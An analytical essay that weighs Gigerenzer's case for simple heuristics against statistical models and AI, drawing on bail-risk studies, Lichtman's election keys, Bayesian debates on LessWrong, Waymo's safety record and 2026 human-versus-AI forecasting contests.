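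Psychology seems to explain less of the rule's accuracy than Gigerenzer suggests. Rounded points are easier to remember, but the first two steps are ordinary statistics, and the rule stays accurate because rounding loses little. The claim that the rule outperformed judges also needs some care, because researchers can only estimate whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

### How a child's life will turn out

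The Fragile Families Challenge tested complex models on a much richer record of people's lives. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four. These entries did only slightly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

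This is good evidence for claim (b), but it does not show that the complex models failed because conditions changed. The organizers held back families at random from the same study, so the test and training families came from the same population. The teams also had only about 2,100 families to train on and six times as many variables as families. With so few cases, overfitting is a constant danger.

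With more data, complex models may predict people's lives better than simple ones. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained life2vec, a neural network of the type used for language, on official records covering about six million Danes. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years better than two simpler methods, life tables and logistic regression. But early death may be easier to predict than a teenager's grades, so the two studies are hard to compare directly.

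### The keys to the White House

*Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) opens with a rule for predicting US presidential elections. The historian Allan Lichtman wrote 13 statements, or "keys", nearly all about the party in the White House. Examples are that the economy is not in recession, the administration has had no major scandal, and the party's candidate is charismatic. If six or more keys are false, the rule predicts that the party will lose. Lichtman derived the keys from the elections of 1860 to 1980 and fixed them before 1984.

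In 2016 Lichtman counted exactly six keys against Hillary Clinton and predicted that Donald Trump would win. The forecaster Nate Silver, whose model combined polls with economic and demographic data, gave Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning. Katsikopoulos and Canellas credit Lichtman with the better call but note that he had said the keys predict the popular vote, which Trump lost.

In 2000 the keys favoured Al Gore, who won the popular vote but not the presidency. Their one miss from 1984 to 2020 was therefore the 2000 election if the target is the presidency, or the 2016 election if it is the popular vote. Either way, they got nine of the ten elections right, which is the score Wang and colleagues give. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the keys with every election since 1984, which is possible only if the target changes between 2000 and 2016.

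In September 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, with at most five keys against her. Trump won both the popular vote and the presidency, so the forecast was wrong by either standard. Silver had argued before the election that at least seven keys favoured Trump. Two informed people applied the same published rule and reached opposite forecasts, because keys such as charisma and foreign-policy success depend on judgment.

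A yes-or-no rule also doesn't show how uncertain its prediction is. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Silver scored 0.51 in 2016 and about 0.25 in 2024, when his final forecast was almost exactly even. If one treats Lichtman's calls as certainties and counts 2016 as a success, he scored 0 in 2016 and 1 in 2024, for an average of 0.50 compared with Silver's 0.38. Two elections are too few to rank the methods, but they show how much of the keys' reputation came from Trump's surprising win in 2016, which Silver's forecast had given a better than one-in-four chance.

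### People against models

The keys, the hiatus rule and the point table are all algorithms, so their successes cannot support claim (c), that people judge better than machines. Testing that claim requires comparing people with models on the same task.

Dressel and Farid's experiment was such a contest, and people and the algorithm nearly tied. But the participants learned after every answer whether they were right, and they saw only a few highly relevant facts. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues varied both conditions, with 645 participants and four sets of records. When they repeated the original set-up, people scored 64%, COMPAS 65% and the researchers' own logistic regression 68%.

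The models did better than people on the other data. Only 11% of defendants were later arrested for violent crime, and COMPAS and the regression each predicted this outcome correctly in 89% of cases. People were right in 83% of cases with feedback and 60% without it. They predicted too many arrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these were. The models' 89% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would be arrested would score about the same.

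A ranking test avoids that problem. Lin and colleagues used records of people on probation and gave participants ten further facts about each person, such as their work and drug use, but no feedback. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, where random choice would give 50%. An existing checklist score captured 74%, and the regression 80%. Participants made little use of the extra facts, though they were not confused by them, while the regression did use them. Judges rarely get prompt feedback and usually have a lot of information, so this condition is closer to a courtroom, although the participants were laypeople.

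The result fits a long record. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians with statistical formulas, many of which only counted the signs for and against a diagnosis. *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, an essay by Collins in Behavioral Scientist, cites a later review of 136 studies in medicine and psychiatry. The algorithm did better in 63, the expert did better in eight, and they tied in 65. Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer's frequent co-author, also accepts in *Human and Artificial Decision Making* (2024) that machines now match or outperform people in several reasoning and decision tasks.

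Collins reconciles this record with Gigerenzer's by noting that most of the winning algorithms were simple. People lose to them partly because they are inconsistent. Suppose that an expert's judgment J equals what his own rule implies, R, plus a random lapse unrelated to R or to the outcome Y. Then

corr(J, Y) = corr(R, Y) × √r

where r is the correlation between his judgments of the same cases on two occasions. Collins mentions software professionals whose repeated estimates correlated at 0.7. The square root of 0.7 is 0.84, so if their rule alone would correlate at 0.50 with the outcome, their actual judgments would manage only 0.42. A computer applying the expert's own rule would beat the expert.

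People can also predict better after learning a simple rule. Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe an experiment in which 215 volunteers used maps of three crimes by each serial murderer to guess where the murderer lived. Volunteers who had learned a simple rule, such as looking inside a circle whose diameter joins the two crimes farthest apart, did about as well as specialist software, while those without a rule did worse.

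The formula treats an expert's departures from his rule as noise, but some may reflect real knowledge. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should override the statistical prediction, for the same reason that Gigerenzer's parent avoids the river after the crocodile attack. Collins accepts that most comparisons between experts and formulas took place in stable settings, and he leaves open whether people do better in unstable ones.

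### When judges override the score

Courts come closer to testing this, because judges can depart from a risk score when they know something it leaves out, but the results conflict. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which judges saw a risk score in some cases but not others. Seeing the score did not make bail decisions more accurate, and the score alone would have been less accurate than judges alone. This is some of the best evidence for claim (c).

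Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm, and seemed to make better use of information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. Human judgment can therefore improve bail decisions, but a general policy of trusting judges over the algorithm would mostly add errors.

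Older studies suggest that even a useful score may change little. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall. Over time, the judges appeared to use the scores less. Stevenson had found similar results in Kentucky.

In Mandeep Dhami's 2003 study of several hundred bail hearings in two London courts, a simple rule predicted 89% of the magistrates' decisions, against 79% for a model that weighed 25 features. The rule was to oppose bail if the prosecution had opposed it, or if the police or an earlier court had imposed conditions. Although this rule predicts magistrates' behaviour well, they may learn little about defendants from using it. Katsikopoulos and Canellas think magistrates use it to protect themselves, because they can be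 blamed if someone they release commits a crime, but nobody can prove that someone they jailed would not have committed one.

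## What have rationalists and AI forecasters made of these ideas, and has AI since 2022 changed the case?

Rationalists, an online community that tries to reason better using probability theory, were discussing Gigerenzer's work years before his 2022 book. Readers of their main forum, LessWrong, mostly lean towards Kahneman in the dispute over heuristics, though some have defended Gigerenzer. People who forecast AI progress, or build AI systems to forecast other events, often belong to the same social circles. They seldom mention Gigerenzer, but their contests test his claims more directly than the rationalists' arguments do.

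### Heuristics and the standard of rationality

An early LessWrong post defended heuristics as a good use of limited computing power. An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and revises all of them with each new piece of evidence, which no brain or computer could do. The post's main example was a 1996 simulation by Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. They gave 500 imaginary people varying amounts of knowledge about 83 German cities and had them pick the larger city in 3,403 pairs. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, which tied with the best of five rival methods, including multiple regression, although it looked up far fewer clues. Choosing the clues at random was still right 64.5% of the time.

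One reader objected that almost any method will win on some problem, so a single contest proves little. The longer dispute was about what makes a judgment rational. One contributor distinguished the standard for evaluating judgments from the advice to give people. On this view, probability theory is the standard, but the best advice may still be to use a heuristic, because people lack the time and knowledge to calculate. Gigerenzer would then have given good advice without replacing the standard.

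Gigerenzer rejects this because he takes ecological rationality itself as the standard. He also points to "less is more" cases, in which a heuristic predicts better than a supposedly rational model that uses more information. He argues that a mere approximation to the rational model could never predict better than the model itself.

Bayesians can answer that the losing model left out what a sensible person would expect before seeing the data. Suppose that a forecaster expects a clue to have a weight of w₀, with variance τ², and that a small sample suggests a weight of ŵ, with error variance s². If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

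(τ²ŵ + s²w₀) / (τ² + s²)

With w₀ = 1, ŵ = 3, τ² = 1 and s² = 4, the estimate is 1.4, much closer to the expected value of 1 than to the noisy sample value of 3. If more data cut s² to 0.1, the estimate would be 2.8. Ordinary regression is the case where τ² is infinite, and it gives 3 for both values of s². Setting τ² to zero gives every clue a weight of 1 whatever the data, which is the equal-weights rule.

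Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that tallying and take-the-best are forms of Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior expectation. In their simulations, the heuristics beat ordinary regression by ignoring information, but a prior of intermediate strength made good use of that information and predicted better than both. Gigerenzer could reply that nobody may know which prior is suitable in an unfamiliar situation.

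### Is uncertainty just another kind of risk?

Many Bayesians also deny that Knight's uncertainty differs in kind from risk. They argue that a manager who says she has no idea whether a rival will launch a product still has a price at which she would stop buying and start selling a ticket that pays $1 if the launch happens. This price serves as her probability. If her prices are inconsistent, she can lose for certain. For example, if she sells a ticket on a launch for 40 cents and one on no launch for 50 cents, she collects 90 cents and must pay out a dollar whatever happens. On this view, the probabilities in roulette and business differ only in how firmly the evidence fixes them.

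Gigerenzer's answer follows Savage, who confined the theory to small worlds. The manager can add "something nobody has thought of" to her list and give it a probability of 10%, but she can't say how much she would lose if it happened, so she can't work out the expected value of her plans. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Taleb's turkey could hold perfectly consistent beliefs until the day it was slaughtered.

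*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, makes a similar argument without relying on Gigerenzer. It compares two people at a poker table. One knows the game and gains from calculating the odds of each hand. The other has never heard of card games and should ask about the rules before estimating any odds. The author trusts probabilities for near-term political events, because forecasters have a track record there, but distrusts most forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

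That track record counts against a strict reading of Knight. Good forecasters consistently do better than chance on elections and wars, which they couldn't do if probabilities for such events meant nothing. But somebody must first write a question with a deadline and a fixed list of answers, which turns a piece of the large world into a small one. The LessWrong post *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* treats that step, deciding what is relevant, as the harder problem and one that computation cannot solve.

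A dispute about AI timelines parallels Gigerenzer's case for simple models. In 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model of when AI would outperform the best programmers. One version of the model assumed that the length of task AI can complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The task length therefore becomes infinite in under four years, however short it is at the start.

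The blogger titotal, a physicist, objected that a complicated model based on so little data can easily be worse than a simple one. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, replied that forecasters should make their best guess about every relevant factor, even without data, and that the model was still the "least bad" available. He accepted several corrections and awarded titotal $500. Neither side could show whether the bias from leaving out a factor was larger than the error from guessing its size.

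Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the AI 2027 story, warned about simple rules in a 2022 essay, "Heuristics That Almost Always Work". His examples include a security guard who dismisses every noise as the wind. The guard is nearly always right but useless on the night burglars come. The recency heuristic doesn't predict change either, but it adjusts a week later, while the guard's rule never does.

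### Compared with what?

A former leader of data science teams wrote a hostile blog review of Gigerenzer's 2022 book. The reviewer mainly objects that Gigerenzer compares algorithms with perfection instead of with unaided people. Gigerenzer lists hiring, bail, elections and flu as areas where AI struggles. In response, the reviewer asks whether staff should read all ten thousand applications for a job, and whether anyone would forecast flu better without a computer.

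This is a good objection to claim (c), that people judge better than machines under uncertainty. It is weaker against claim (b), since Gigerenzer did test Google's flu model against a workable alternative, last week's number. The reviewer also assumes that people do worse than machines, though the judges in the Wisconsin bail trial were more accurate than the risk score alone.

The reviewer also argues that simple rules depend on computers more than they appear to. Someone has to choose the variables and cut-offs, usually with statistical software, and anyone who can do that could run a stronger method instead. This is true of the points table for court appearances, but managers chose the airline's nine-month rule from experience. A defendant may also value transparency more than a little extra accuracy.

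The review is strongest on language models. The book came out months before ChatGPT, and the reviewer found no discussion of the GPT models that already existed. Gigerenzer wrote that without understanding, even a good translation program remains an "idiot savant". The reviewer estimates that more than a billion people have used Google Translate, few of whom would have paid a human translator, so for most of them the realistic alternative was no translation.

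### Self-driving cars

Engineers call a car Level 5 if it can drive itself anywhere a person could, and Level 4 if it can do so only in certain areas or conditions. Gigerenzer predicted in the book that Level 5 cars would not come, and that cities would instead redesign their roads for Level 4 cars, such as by closing highways to human drivers. He said he still expected this in an interview on El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*.

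Gigerenzer has been right about the level so far. Waymo, which has offered driverless rides to the public around Phoenix since 2020, runs its cars only in areas it has chosen and mapped, but on ordinary city streets shared with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo made the task more predictable by limiting where its cars go, without anyone having to rebuild the roads or ban other drivers. Cities have so far had to change much less than Gigerenzer expected under the adapt-to-AI principle.

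Waymo's safety record also provides the comparison with people that the reviewer wanted. The review cites studies in which Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury-causing crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers.

The stable-world principle still predicts trouble in situations the cars have rarely met. For example, a person who sees police cars holding back traffic beside a construction site knows to wait, but a driverless car may have little experience of such a situation.

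People may therefore handle some rare situations better, but the self-driving car has a better overall injury record, in traffic that Gigerenzer considers too uncertain for it. Its average over millions of miles can be better than that of human drivers even if it handles the few strangest situations badly.

### Forecasting contests between people and AI

Driving produces vast amounts of data, whereas an election or a war may have few close precedents. If people have an advantage under uncertainty, it should show up when they forecast such events. Most AI forecasters are language models inside a program that makes them search for news, divide up the research and combine several estimates.

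The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and machines. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot came third. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on the Metaculus site then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now thought they were close. In November, Alexander (2026) listed the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* among the contests in which AI now equalled or beat the best people.

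Luck can strongly affect results on only fifty questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

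ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also shows near-parity. Its index is equivalent to

100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the average Brier score. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% to everything scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports 68.9 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record), 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. Language models without special tuning score a little over 61.

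These numbers are less comparable than they look. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects in *Not So Fast* that the people in the study could not update their forecasts or discuss them, although teams usually outperform individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are sound.

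A very simple rule, copying the market price, does well on the same benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price indicates how likely they think an event is. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have done by copying the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This supports claim (b), but as in the flu test, the rule copies the result of a much larger effort, in this case the work of many forecasters, some of them now machines.

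Simple rules also help inside the bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a survey of bot makers in which the practice that best distinguished the stronger winning bots from the weaker ones was capping forecasts to keep them from getting too close to 0% or 100%.

Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that language models' forecasting accuracy varied sharply with the subject and the wording of the question. About a year before Alexander reviewed the field, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought top superforecasters were still better at these. Such questions matter most for policy, and answering them takes some idea of what causes what.

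In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment expects machines to do very well where data are plentiful and the environment is "relatively stable", which is close to Gigerenzer's view. But people disagree about which environments those are. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests that bots may forecast finance slightly better than people do because it is a contained field with a lot of data. For Gigerenzer, finance is a textbook case of uncertainty, in which splitting money equally can beat optimization. His principle gives no clear prediction for a field where data are plentiful but the patterns keep changing.

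### Why might language models forecast well?

Gigerenzer is unimpressed by language models. He told El Podcast that they "work by correlations between words; that's not understanding". In *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025), an interview with LMU, his old university in Munich, he called ChatGPT "a statistical machine". He dismissed the idea of an all-powerful superintelligence as a distraction and said the danger comes from the billionaires who control AI. As evidence he cited Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, whose answers contradicted one of Musk's claims and supported it the next day.

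He may be right about understanding, but that doesn't mean language models must forecast badly. His own flu rule involves no understanding of influenza, yet it outperformed Google's model. A forecast needs useful information about the world, however the forecaster gets it.

Language models may get much of that information from pretraining, when they learn from huge amounts of text. In the example from *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system called FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and fifty years of failed vaccine research. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Nobody has seen colds halve before, but much is known about viruses, vaccines and ambitious health projects.

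This suggests a hypothesis about the forecasting results. A heuristic works with little data because its designer has built in an assumption that fits the environment. Pretraining may give a language model many such assumptions, learned from text instead of chosen by hand. In the formula for a clue's weight, the model would start with a good w₀ and need little new evidence. General patterns, such as how often governments fall or projects run late, would still have to be stable, but the details of each case would not.

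Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, which explicitly builds on Gigerenzer's ecological rationality. They wanted to explain human learning without designing a heuristic for each task. They had a language model invent about 10,000 everyday problems of each type, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its salt, fat and protein. They then trained a smaller neural network on these problems, so it learned what such problems are usually like and could learn a new one from a few examples.

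The invented problems resembled real ones. In the tasks that involved predicting one quantity from another, about 75% of the relationships were straight lines, mostly sloping upwards, which is also the kind people learn most easily. Across 15 experiments, the trained network predicted people's choices better than several established psychological models did. When people had to extend a pattern beyond the data they had seen, the network's squared error in predicting their answers was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a similar network with hand-made assumptions.

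Language models therefore seem to contain usable knowledge of how everyday problems are structured. But Jagadish and colleagues tested how well a network matches human behaviour, not how well a language model forecasts elections. The contest results could have other causes, such as better news searches, averaging over many attempts and access to market prices.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists sceptical of AI hype, explain a tie differently. They think political events are so random that trained people already forecast them nearly as accurately as possible, and they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better. That prediction will fail if bots come to clearly beat the best human teams, but if bots level off, the near-tie of 2026 may reflect a limit on how accurately anyone can forecast such events.

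The pretraining hypothesis also implies that AI systems should do badly where the general patterns break down, and AI progress may be such a case. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. Because the human forecasters failed too, this doesn't support claim (c) as a general rule. However, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that some AI specialists have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, so people with close knowledge of a changing field may still have an advantage.
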